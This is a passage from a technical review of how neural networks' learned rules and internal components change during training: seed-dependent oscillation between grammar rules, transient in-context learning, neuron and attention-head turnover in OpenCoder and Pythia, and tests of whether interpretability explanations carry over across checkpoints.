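The architecture and optimiser may influence this instability as well as the data, but Qin and colleagues kept both the same for each task. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) varied them in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. Small changes such as adding normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal signals at a similar scale, made training on arithmetic tasks much less sensitive to the seed. Removing such layers and the shortcut connections from an image classifier made its previously consistent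 training vary between seeds. They measured the course of training and the time to convergence, not the choice between two rules, but a different architecture might also steady some of the oscillating runs.

### The effect of diversity

Qin and colleagues also varied how many different sentence structures appeared among the copied statements. Two sentences have the same structure if one can become the other by swapping words, as with "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples". The number of statements stayed at 50,000, all of them center-embedded:

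| Different structures | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable |
| 50 or more | Stable, following the hierarchical rule |

When all the copied statements shared one structure, the networks applied the hierarchical rule to test statements with that structure or a similar one. On very different structures they scored about 25%, no better than guessing. Qin and colleagues call this memorization. With five structures, accuracy no longer depended on how similar a test statement was to the copied ones.

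The networks had learned to apply the rule within a narrow range of structures, so "memorization" is a slightly misleading name here. They could not have memorized the questions formed from center-embedded statements, because the training data contained none.

The same three stages appeared when 99% of the copied statements were right-branching and only the structures in the remaining 1% varied, except that the most diverse data led to the linear rule. Diversity therefore affected whether a run settled on a general rule, and the share of center-embedded statements affected which one. A network can also be stable without following either rule on all inputs, as the memorizing runs were.

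### What an intermediate accuracy can mean

An average out-of-distribution accuracy of 50% can arise in several ways. If the average covers several seeds, half the seeds may score 0% and half 100%. Ahuja and colleagues, for instance, report an average of about 75% over five seeds, some of which reached 100%. If the average covers several checkpoints of one run, the network may have alternated between the rules. Even at a single checkpoint, the network may follow different rules for different inputs, or its margins may be so small that each answer depends on noise.

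These cases differ in the records of individual answers:

| Cause | Accuracy over time | Individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alternation between rules | Swings between about 0% and 100% | Nearly all change together |
| Division of inputs between rules | Steady at 50% | The same sentences stay right, and they share some feature |
| Independent noise | Steady near 50% | Changes are scattered across sentences |

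Accuracy over time can reveal alternation, and churn can distinguish the other two causes. Churn is zero if the inputs are permanently divided, but at least 50% if each answer is independently right half the time.

Wrong answers can also help distinguish a network that follows the rules from one that guesses. A network that follows one of the two rules on each sentence always moves an auxiliary that one of them would move. A network that guesses among four auxiliaries will, half the time, pick one that neither rule would move. Saving checkpoints more often around a swing also helps, because a network that alternates between the rules every few hundred steps could look erratic when sampled every 2,000.

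Qin and colleagues broke down accuracy by sentence structure for the memorizing runs and found that the inputs were divided, but for the oscillating runs they plotted accuracy over the whole test set. The large swings in that accuracy rule out independent noise as the main cause. They don't show that every sentence switched from one rule to the other, since some structures might have switched while others stayed the same.

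*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) shows why it is useful to keep records of individual outputs. It follows single outputs of a generative model, each from a fixed random starting point, as the model trains on data that satisfies a rule. The outputs begin to satisfy the rule at almost the same time. Much later, some of them switch back and forth between satisfying and violating it.

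### Both rules inside one network

Ahuja and colleagues looked for the two rules inside networks trained on the question task. They switched off chosen attention heads (components that move information between words) without changing the remaining weights. At step 15,000, one full network had an out-of-distribution accuracy of 30%. Switching off one set of heads raised this to 100%, and switching off a different set lowered it to 0% while in-distribution accuracy stayed at 100%.

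At about step 6,000, pruning first revealed a part of the network that followed the linear rule. At about step 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%, pruning also revealed a part that followed the hierarchical rule. Pruning continued to find both parts until the end of training, even though the full network's answers came closer to the hierarchical rule. A network that contains both parts could oscillate between the rules by changing how much each part contributes.

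The pruning itself may have created these parts, since the researchers chose the heads by their effect on test sentences. They found neither rule when they pruned untrained networks, but a trained network has more useful components to combine. A better control was a network trained with 10,000 extra examples that fit only the hierarchical rule. The researchers tried 128 pruning settings on it and found no part that followed the linear rule. This suggests that the ambiguous data, not the pruning, produced the linear part. But networks with one head per layer averaged about 70% accuracy even though pruning usually found neither part in them, so a network can reach an intermediate accuracy without separate parts.

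### In-context learning that appears and fades

One strategy can also replace another while the training loss keeps falling. In-context learning is the ability to perform a new task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one image to label. The character in the final image always appeared among the eight, so a network could copy its label from there. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights.

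To separate the strategies, they randomly relabelled the characters as 0 or 1 in each test sequence, which made the stored labels useless. During long training runs, accuracy on this test rose and then fell, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped before the peak, so in-context learning had looked permanent. Penalising large weights seemed to prevent the decline in accuracy.

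Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with a two-layer network (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*). The strategy that took over was a hybrid, in which the network recalled the label from its weights but could do so only if that label appeared somewhere in the context. To see which strategy controlled the answers, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context. A network that reads the context gives the swapped label, while one that relies on its weights gives the original label. The answers shifted gradually from the swapped label to the original, and the strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

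The two strategies also shared components. Replacing the network's second layer with the one from the end of training barely changed its behaviour at any checkpoint after the early phase, so the strategy changed mainly in the first layer. A new network learned very slowly on data that only in-context learning could solve, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the finished second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. They therefore describe the strategies as both competing and cooperating.

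A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how this works:

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × |a|² × |d|²

E₁ is the error of in-context learning and E₂ is the error of the hybrid strategy. The vector a represents the parts used only by in-context learning, and d represents those used only by the hybrid strategy. Both errors also depend on shared parts. In-context learning develops first because a has fewer numbers to learn than d. Once E₁ is zero, the loss still contains μ × E₂, so training continues to improve the hybrid strategy. As E₂ approaches zero, the last term of the loss penalises keeping both a and d, and a shrinks to zero.

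If μ is zero, the loss no longer favours the hybrid strategy in the long run, so the faster strategy should persist. To test this, the researchers made the matching image in the context identical to the one to be labelled, which makes copying its label easier. In-context learning then lasted until the end of training.

### A blend of two strategies

A network may also combine two strategies within each prediction. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, using tasks such as predicting the next ball from an urn. A memorizing strategy infers which training urn the earlier balls probably came from. A generalizing strategy estimates the proportions from the earlier balls, so it also works for new urns. A weighted average of the two strategies' predictions closely matched the networks' outputs throughout training.

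In their account, the weight depends on the number of training steps, N:

log-odds of memorizing = γ × N^(1−α) × (loss advantage) − (complexity penalty)

Here γ and α are constants fitted to the networks' outputs. The generalizing strategy dominates at first because it is simpler, and memorizing takes over once training has gone on long enough that its lower loss outweighs its greater complexity. With α = 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would make the changeover happen four times as late. More training tasks make memorizing more complex and reduce its advantage in loss, so they delay the changeover more than proportionally.

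A blend could explain large swings in accuracy without large changes inside the network. Suppose the linear rule has a weight of 0.51 and the hierarchical rule 0.49 on every test statement, and each rule gives its own answer a probability of 1. The network then scores 0%. If the weights become 0.49 and 0.51, it scores 100%. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their account to sequences like the training data, so applying it to Qin and colleagues' test statements is only a conjecture. If it does apply, the margins on those statements should be small before and after a swing, whereas with a complete change of strategy they would be large both times.

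*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) disputes the need for two strategies. It argues that training always moves towards the memorizing solution, and that an early approximation of this solution happens to resemble the generalizing one. If so, a rule that fits an intermediate checkpoint may describe an incomplete version of the memorizing solution, and the network may have no separate component for that rule.

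### How much carries over to large models

The question task is artificial in that no training answer distinguishes the two rules. When Ahuja and colleagues added their 10,000 distinguishing examples to the original 100,000, the networks soon generalized perfectly and continued to do so. Ordinary text contains many sentences that distinguish common grammatical rules, so large language models are unlikely to alternate between these two rules for forming questions. Similar instability is more plausible where training examples rarely distinguish two rules.

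In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) came closer to natural language by training GPT-2 small on English Wikipedia text. They removed deeply nested sentences and sentences with another noun phrase between the subject and its verb. After two stages of training on this filtered text, the models chose the correct verb form in 56.0% of artificial test pairs, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was 61.5% when sentences of the removed kinds made up half of the first stage's sentences.

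The missing sentences therefore matter in natural text too, although the effect was modest and most of the network was frozen in the second stage. The study also averages over three seeds and whole benchmarks, so it can't show whether any model followed a rule. For example, a model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would score 50%, the same as guessing, if that noun agreed with the subject in half of the pairs.

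There is better evidence that seeds can split into distinct groups outside these grammar tasks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports such splits in multiple-choice question answering and synthetic tasks. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that some abilities of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights appear suddenly, at times that vary with the seed. But gaining an ability at a random time is different from switching repeatedly between two rules.

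The experiments give little reason to expect in-context learning to decline similarly in large language models. Singh and colleagues' 2023 study did not test such models, and it found that the decline came later with more classes and a moderately uneven mix of common and rare ones, both typical of language. Under Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the delay can become unlimited when there are so many tasks that both strategies make nearly the same predictions.

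The PolyPythias checkpoints would allow a more direct test of rules. A researcher could choose two rules that rarely disagree on ordinary text, write sentences on which they do disagree, and record the prediction of each seed's model for every sentence at each late checkpoint.

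## Stable behaviour, changing components

A network can keep giving the same answers while the parts that produce them change. This is possible under the theory of drift because weights can move in directions that leave the loss unchanged. An explanation that names particular neurons could therefore become false even though the outputs stay the same.

### Neurons that respond to Python constructs

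Wilam looked for such changes in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, at 35 checkpoints between 4.2 billion and 2.03 trillion training tokens. The learning rate was constant throughout, so a falling rate cannot explain any slowing of the changes. Neighbouring checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart at first and up to 91,000 later.

The study covers 169 constructs, which are named pieces of Python such as the keyword "for", the built-in function "len" or a list comprehension. The model has 147,456 neurons in its MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token position separately. For each of these neurons, Wilam calculated how much higher the average activation is on prompts where a construct's token plays its grammatical role than on prompts where the same token appears in a string, a comment or a name. The 5% of neurons with the largest difference (7,373) are the construct's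 "carriers". Carriers are defined by how they respond, so the model does not necessarily use them.

The measured carrier set also depends a little on the choice of prompts. Wilam generated every set of prompts twice, with different surrounding code, and compared the two resulting carrier sets at the same checkpoint. They shared about 84% of their members, whereas two random sets would share 5%. A difference of about 16% between two checkpoints could therefore come from the prompts alone, so only turnover beyond that counts as a change in the network. Both versions used the same eight basic code structures per construct, so the 16% does not include variation between structures.

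### Three timescales

For 16 of the constructs, grammar largely determines the next token at certain positions, such as the colon after "for x in y". Wilam followed the loss at these positions in 24 series. Between 4.2 billion and 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training, the loss fell in 15 of them. Over the remaining 96% of training, it stayed flat in 20 and rose in 4. Where only one token was allowed, the loss was about 0.09 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.91 for the correct token.

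The model's reliance on the carriers grew for longer. At three points in training, Wilam removed the current carriers of each of the 16 constructs and compared the rise in loss with the rise after removing a random set of the same size:

| Training tokens | Median extra loss (nats) | 95% interval | Constructs with a positive extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 billion | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 12 of 16 |
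| 84 billion | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 14 of 16 |
| 2.03 trillion | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 14 of 16 |

An extra loss of 0.40 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about a third. The last two intervals overlap widely, so the evidence that reliance kept growing after 84 billion tokens is weaker than the evidence that it existed. At the end of training, removing the carriers did more damage than removing any of 320 random sets for only 8 of the 16 constructs.

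Membership of the carrier sets never settled for any of the 169 constructs, though it changed more and more slowly. Between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, turnover beyond noise fell from 54% to 19% during the first 84 billion tokens. Between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, it fell from 40% to 30% over the rest of the run. Including the 16% due to noise, nearly half of a measured set was still changing between checkpoints that far apart at the end of the run.

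By then, only 14% of the carriers measured at 84 billion tokens were still in the current sets. Removing the old carriers raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons, but this difference could be due to chance (interval −0.01 to 0.42). A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, still recognised the constructs with more than 99% accuracy, so the information remained easy to read from the neurons as a group even though most of the individual carriers had changed.

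"Settled behaviour" here means only that the average loss is flat. Individual predictions with small margins may still change. The model also hadn't learned everything about these constructs. At the end, it still had a loss of about 2.5 nats on names that a construct had introduced, such as the loop variable x, when the code reused them.

### Would the test have detected settling?

The finding that no construct settled is informative only if the method can detect settling. Wilam therefore tested the method by adding artificial settlings to the measured turnover curves at five points in training, between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The method detected more than 99% of the abrupt settlings at every point, and more than 99% of the gradual ones that began by 500 billion tokens. It detected none of the gradual ones that began at 1 trillion tokens or later, because they were still under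 way when the record ended. It reported no settling in the 338 unaltered curves used as a check. The method could therefore have missed a gradual settling that began late in training, but it probably would have detected an earlier or more abrupt one.

Wilam changed the rule for detecting when a construct settles after seeing the data. The original rule compared each checkpoint with a later one that had 1.25 to 2 times as many training tokens. Near the end of the run, only the closest of these later checkpoints exist, and closer checkpoints are more alike, so twelve constructs appeared to settle at exactly the same moment. The corrected rule counts a settling only if two ways of choosing the comparison checkpoint agree and at least two more checkpoints follow. Changing a rule after seeing the data is grounds for suspicion, but the artificial settlings provided a test of the corrected version.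 The same mistake could affect any study that measures churn between unevenly spaced checkpoints.

### Neurons that leave and return

Of the neurons that left a construct's carrier set, 57% later returned. Only 17% of comparison neurons, which were outside the set at the same moment, later entered it. A typical absence lasted 10,000 steps. Most departures were real changes, since in 92.5% of them the neuron's response fell by more than it differed between the two versions of the prompts.

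The sets of carriers did not recur as a whole. For 167 of the 169 constructs, each checkpoint's set was always most similar to that of a neighbouring checkpoint. The network was therefore not switching back and forth between a few fixed sets, although the runs that oscillated between two grammar rules might have led us to expect that. Wilam describes the carriers as a changing sample from a lasting pool of suitable neurons.

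If each carrier set were drawn independently from a fixed pool, with every neuron equally likely to be chosen, an overlap of 14% would imply a pool of about 53,000 neurons (7,373/0.14), more than a third of all the neurons measured. A smaller pool that slowly changes is at least as plausible.

Wilam considers five possible causes and finds most support for the idea that many different sets of neurons can do the same job and that training moves the network among them. The movement of the weights is consistent with this. Early in the run, the weights in the one layer that Wilam measured moved 65% as far over 20,000 to 30,000 steps as independent random steps would have carried them. Late in the run, the figure was 30%. The weights seem to have been confined to a shrinking region. Why the region shrank at a constant learning rate is unknown.

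On a side branch of the training run, the learning rate decayed between 1.57 and 1.67 trillion tokens, and carrier turnover slowed for all 169 constructs. The loss also fell below its earlier floor in 7 of 23 series, as expected if noise at a fixed learning rate had been keeping it high. But the mix of training data changed at the same time, so either change could be responsible. All of this evidence comes from one run of one model and from generated Python prompts, so results may differ for other models and for ordinary language.

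### The same steps, carried out by different heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a similar contrast at a coarser level. It followed circuits, which are sets of network components that together carry out one behaviour, through the training of Pythia models. Its main example was a naming task with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary".

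The finished models solve this task in three steps. Some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others pass this information on, so that later heads attend less to "John". The last group copies the remaining name to the output or lowers the score of the repeated one.

In the model with 160 million weights, individual heads gained and lost these jobs. One head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Performance stayed roughly level, apparently because other heads compensated. To test whether the steps had changed, the researchers identified the heads doing each job at every checkpoint after the circuit had formed and measured how much of the relevant effect passed through them. This share was always above 70% for the last step and generally above 50% for the others, with no large shifts when heads changed jobs.

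This is good evidence that the three steps persisted, but it doesn't rule out other changes. Up to half of the effect at the earlier steps passed through other parts of the network, where the computation could have changed without affecting the result. The researchers tested the algorithm only on this task and warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions.

A more detailed study of another task, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), examined how Pythia models choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". It found that attention heads changed while many neurons stayed. The model with a billion weights got 99% of the sentence pairs right at step 2,000 and 95% at the end. Early in training, two heads carried the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Later a third head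 did this instead.

Yao and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons at the subject that accounted for at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. They tested this both by replacing the neurons' activations with averages and by swapping in activations from the sentence with the other grammatical number. At step 18,000 the set had 21 neurons, 18 of which were still in it at the end of training. In a typical run of the 410-million-weight model, 85% of the neurons in the smallest set found at any checkpoint were in the sets at every checkpoint after step 8,000. Some neurons that persisted in the larger model changed which attention head they worked through.

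### Why some studies find lasting neurons

Wilam also discusses a 2025 study in which Nandan and colleagues matched "universal" neurons across five GPT-2 models trained with different seeds. More than 80% of these neurons persisted between steps 100,000 and 300,000. The studies differ in what they count as a relevant neuron, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the constant turnover in OpenCoder.

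Yao and colleagues chose a few dozen neurons for their effect on the output, while Wilam chose thousands for their response to a construct. A neuron that responds to a construct but barely affects the prediction can leave the set without changing the prediction much. Set size alone may not explain the difference, because Wilam found nearly the same relative rate of change in the top 1% of neurons. However, even the smallest sets in that comparison had 744 neurons. The training schedule may also matter, since the Pythia models were trained with a decaying learning rate and OpenCoder with a constant one.

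The spacing of checkpoints also affects what counts as persistence. If we compare only steps 100,000 and 300,000, a neuron that left the carrier set and returned in between counts as having stayed. But wide spacing alone cannot explain the high figures, because carrier sets became less alike as the distance between checkpoints grew.

The choice of overlap measure can matter as much. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, in three models with about a billion active weights. Within the first 2% of training, a test of attention patterns could already find two-thirds of the heads in the final set. Yet only about a third of all the heads in either the early or final set were in both. The second figure is lower because it also counts heads that qualified early but not at the end. For example, if 20 heads qualify early, 12 qualify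 at the end and 8 qualify both times, the early set contains two-thirds of the final set (8 of 12), but only a third of all the heads are in both sets (8 of 24).

Some of this turnover changed the heads' labels more than their function. Xu removed groups of heads that no longer passed the test for induction. Heads that had come to attend mostly to the first token no longer contributed to induction, but heads that had come to attend to earlier copies of the current token still did, because finding an earlier copy is one step in continuing a pattern. A list of heads based on attention patterns alone would have left out the second group.

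### An early mechanism that the final model hides

The steps found in a finished model may differ from those that produced its earlier answers. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the naming task at the start of training, before the mature circuit had formed. Comparing only the scores of the two names, they found that Pythia models went through a phase of scoring the wrong name higher. At step 2,000, the 160-million-weight model scored the correct name higher in only 31.7% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout this phase. Nine other runs of the same size, with changes to the seed, data order or starting weights, all showed the same dip.

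At that checkpoint, a group of attention heads was copying the repeated name to the output. Dahiya and Blondin selected these heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name moved the model's preference towards the correct answer. In a second test, Dahiya and Blondin changed the information the heads received about the name at its first mention. The heads then raised the score of the substituted name, which shows they were copying a name, not favouring "John" for some other reason.

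The head that does most to suppress the repeated name in the finished model was almost inactive at this point. It gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the name, compared with 85% a thousand steps later and 93% at the end. Dahiya and Blondin then put this head's final weights into the model from step 2,000 and left everything else unchanged. The average score of the correct name minus that of the repeated one rose from −0.75 to +0.85. In the finished model it was +3.79, so this one head recovered

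(0.85 + 0.75) / (3.79 + 0.75) ≈ 35%

of the improvement. In two larger models the same procedure recovered 68% and 41%.

The network's internal state at the second mention also went from hindering the correct choice to helping it. Replacing that state with random values of the same overall size improved the average score difference by 0.92 at step 2,000 but reduced it by 4.13 at the end of training. Someone who analysed only the finished model would find information that helps it choose correctly, with little sign that it had once done the opposite.

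The rule "prefer the repeated name" would therefore have had a fidelity of about 68% at step 2,000 and close to zero at the end. These fidelity figures apply only to the choice between the two names, because at step 2,000 the model usually ranked other words above both.

This result is compatible with the stable algorithm that Tigges and colleagues found, because they tested the algorithm only after all its components had appeared. The reversal also occurred within the first few thousand of 143,000 training steps, so it gives no reason to expect a similar one late in training. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying develops before suppression.

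### Heads that exchange roles

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, traced roles through all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B. In their task, the model has to close the most recent open bracket with a bracket of the right type. They set one attention head's output to zero at a time and measured how far this reduced the score of the correct bracket relative to a wrong one. A positive number means that the head was helping. These are the results for three heads in the same layer:

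| Training step | Head 2 | Head 4 | Head 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.01 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| 3,000 | 0.21 | −0.14 | 0.24 |
| 5,000 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 32,000 | 0.12 | −0.24 | −0.08 |
| 143,000 | 0.22 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

Head 4 was the only one of the three that helped at step 1,000, but at step 3,000 the model did better without it. Head 5 helped for a time and then stopped, and head 2 was still helping at the end. However, Pythia-1B was still learning the task. With four types of bracket, it reached only about 60% accuracy on closing brackets, so the changes in which heads helped may have been part of its improvement.

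The eight heads in the first layer are a better example of components changing while performance stays similar. On strings with four types of bracket, the correct bracket's average advantage over a wrong one was 3.55 at step 32,000 and 3.54 at step 143,000, the end of training. At step 32,000, removing all eight heads together reduced this advantage by 2.80, but removing them one at a time reduced it by a total of only 0.08. At step 143,000, removing them together reduced it by 1.56, and removing them one at a time reduced it by a total of 1.33.

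The sum at step 32,000 is low partly because positive and negative effects cancelled out. But even the absolute values of the separate effects add up to only 0.46. The heads must have been able to compensate for one another, and by the end they had largely lost this ability. Testing the heads one at a time at step 32,000 would have missed most of the group's importance. The two checkpoints had equal scores, but accuracy fluctuated between them.

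### Claims about components and claims about algorithms

These findings affect an explanation differently depending on whether it says which components do the work or only what steps they carry out:

| Finding | Claim that names components | Claim that names only an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers in OpenCoder keep changing | A list of responding neurons goes out of date | Untested, because a stable loss fits one algorithm or several |
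| Name-copying heads change in Pythia | Fails for heads that lose their job | Holds for this task once the circuit has formed |
| Agreement heads change but most of the key neurons stay | Fails for the heads and mostly holds for the neurons | Plausible, but not tested separately |
| Copying comes before suppression | The final list omits what drove the early answers | Fails for the early checkpoints |
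| Bracket heads exchange roles | Holds only for a stated training step | Untested at earlier steps, because the researchers established the algorithm in the final model |

A claim about an algorithm can stay true when the components change, partly because it is less specific. For example, "Some heads detect the repeated name, and others suppress it" is true whichever heads do so, but a researcher cannot use it to decide which head to switch off. The amount of detail an explanation needs depends on its use, but an explanation that names components should always specify the checkpoint.

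Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion weights and found that the circuits for a task moved to other components, even when the model had already mastered the task. The attention parts of the circuits moved more than the MLP parts. This movement matters for fine-tuning methods that first locate the components important to a task, then update only those and freeze the rest. Such methods may freeze components that the circuit would otherwise have moved to.

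## Tests of whether explanations carry over

Because a network's components can change while its answers stay the same, an accurate explanation of one network may be wrong about another, or about a later checkpoint of the same run. Researchers can test this by using the explanation to predict answers before looking at them. They can also explain several checkpoints separately and compare the results, but some of the differences may then come from the explanation method rather than from training.

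### Two rules for judging brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit all the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that every closing bracket follow the opening bracket it belongs to. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols, and the string has n symbols, the rules are

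counting: o(n) = c(n)

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

The counting rule and the nesting rule disagree on the string "())(". The counting rule accepts it because it has two brackets of each kind. The nesting rule rejects it because its first three symbols include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. The rules never disagreed on the training data, where half of the strings satisfied both, like "(())", and half satisfied neither, like "()))".

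The out-of-distribution test consists of 1,000 strings, such as "())(", that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order. The nesting rule determines the correct answer, so a network that follows it scores 100% and one that follows the counting rule scores 0%.

The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Each of the 18 combinations had 15 runs, using five sets of starting weights and three data orders. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy in-distribution. Out of distribution, 66 networks scored 0%, 28 scored at least 90%, and only three rejected every string. In some cases, changing only the starting weights or only the data order shifted the score by more than 90 percentage points.

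The networks' answers formed clusters, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that a network either follows a rule or doesn't. But many networks fell in between, especially those with three layers. Only 53% of all the networks settled at a score of at most 20% or at least 80% before training ended.

### A third rule that appears only on new strings

Eighteen one-layer networks formed a separate cluster. On the out-of-distribution strings, they answered "true" if the first symbol was an opening bracket and "false" otherwise. They scored about 55% because that share of the strings begins with a closing bracket. They can't have relied on this rule in-distribution, where it gives the right answer for all the true strings but only half of the false ones, or 75% overall.

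For these networks, the counting rule would have a fidelity of at least 99% on strings like the training data. Its fidelity would be only about 45% on the new strings, all of which the rule accepts, so the explanation can fail even if the network's weights don't change.

All 18 networks had trained without weight decay. With weight decay, every one-layer network ended up following the counting rule. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol heuristic is left over from early training, that the network learns to suppress it on strings like the training data, and that weight decay eventually removes it.

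Many one-layer networks that ended up with the counting rule had scored near 55% on the new strings at earlier checkpoints, when their in-distribution accuracy was already at least 99%. A first-symbol rule fitted to the new strings at that stage would later have failed, and in-distribution accuracy would have changed too little to reveal the failure.

However, a network's score alone does not show whether it uses the heuristic. Li and colleagues could check individual answers at five checkpoints per run. At those checkpoints, one-layer networks that scored between 54% and 56% almost always judged by the first symbol. Networks with two or three layers also passed through this range but did not use the heuristic.

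### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a network would follow on new strings by examining its attention heads on in-distribution strings only. They measured how much attention each head placed on each bracket from the end-of-string marker, where the network outputs its answer. They call a position a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones. In "())(" only the third position is a violation.

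A head tracks violations on a string if it gives every violation more attention than every other position, or if it gives every violation less. A head counted as hierarchical if it tracked violations on at least 80% of the strings that contained both violations and other positions. Networks with at least one hierarchical head were predicted to follow the nesting rule.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the new strings. However, only 68% of the networks that scored above 50% had such a head, so the method missed the rest. The 50% cut-off is also lenient, because a network that scores 60% breaks the nesting rule on 40% of the strings.

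Li and colleagues then tested predictions on networks held out from the fitting of the predictors. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is chance:

| Predictor | Networks held out at random | Whole training settings held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
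| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the held-out networks were chosen at random, depth, width and weight decay predicted the rule better than attention did. In the last column, the networks being compared differed in only one of these settings, width, which had no significant effect on the rule, so the settings could hardly do better than chance. This column is the better test of what attention adds, and attention's score of 0.73 makes it a useful but far from reliable predictor.

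The same approach worked less well on the task of turning statements into questions. Li and colleagues trained 79 networks that differed essentially only in their seed, and looked for heads that attended to the main auxiliary, the word the hierarchical rule moves. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% favoured the hierarchical rule on new sentences. They made up 85% of all the networks that favoured it, which implies a total of about 53 of the 79. Predicting the rule from whether a network had the head would therefore be right for 72% of the networks, compared with 67% for always guessing "hierarchical". The head is still somewhat informative, since only about 8 of the 20 networks without it favoured the hierarchical rule.

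All these predictions concern networks that had finished training. They do not show whether a change in attention during a single run would reveal a change of rule, for example in one of the runs that oscillated between grammar rules.

### A predictive pattern that works against the rule

Most hierarchical heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last position is a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. The out-of-distribution strings all contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so their last position is never a violation.

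To test whether the networks depended on these patterns, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all preceding positions. In-distribution accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average. Out of distribution, accuracy fell in networks with violation-detecting heads but rose in networks with sign-matching heads. Both types of head were associated with the nesting rule, but the sign-matching pattern apparently made the networks follow it less well. Changing one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

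This result depends on classifying the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching in-distribution consistently favoured violations on those strings. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their in-distribution behaviour, as they had for the main predictions, flattening attention tended to lower out-of-distribution accuracy for both types. Hierarchical heads identified on the new strings also predicted the nesting rule (94% of the networks with one scored above 50%), so a pattern can predict a rule and still work against it. But Li and colleagues call this "a proof of existence", not a general result. In the question task, removing the predictive pattern changed average accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point.

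They suggest that sign-matching heads may be a by-product of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. In either case, the presence of a sign-matching head can be a good predictor that a network follows the nesting rule, even if the head does nothing to implement it. A causal test on familiar strings would not have settled the matter, because the effects of flattening attention on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24).

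### Attributions that change between checkpoints

A feature attribution is a simpler kind of explanation, which gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a measure called ERI-M for how much attributions change as a model trains. Let A₁ to Aₘ be the attributions for one input at m successive checkpoints, and let d be a measure of the distance between two sets of attributions. Then

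drift = (d(A₁, A₂) + d(A₂, A₃) + … + d(Aₘ₋₁, Aₘ)) / (m − 1)

ERI-M = 1 / (1 + drift)

The drift is the average change in the attributions from one checkpoint to the next, and ERI-M is 1 when the attributions never change. Both values depend on the distance measure chosen and on how far apart the checkpoints are.

Attributions can score high on stability and still be wrong. As Sengupta and colleagues point out, a method that gives the same attributions for every input and every model is perfectly stable but explains nothing. Integrated Gradients, a common method, had an ERI-M of 0.987 on a CIFAR-10 image classifier. But it mainly highlighted edges, and deleting pixels in order of their supposed importance did not steadily lower the classifier's score.

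Their results also include a case where random attributions look more stable than real ones. On recordings of brain activity, random attributions had a drift of 0.60, compared with 0.68 for Integrated Gradients. However, the exact figures need caution because the same results include a negative drift, which is impossible for an average of distances.

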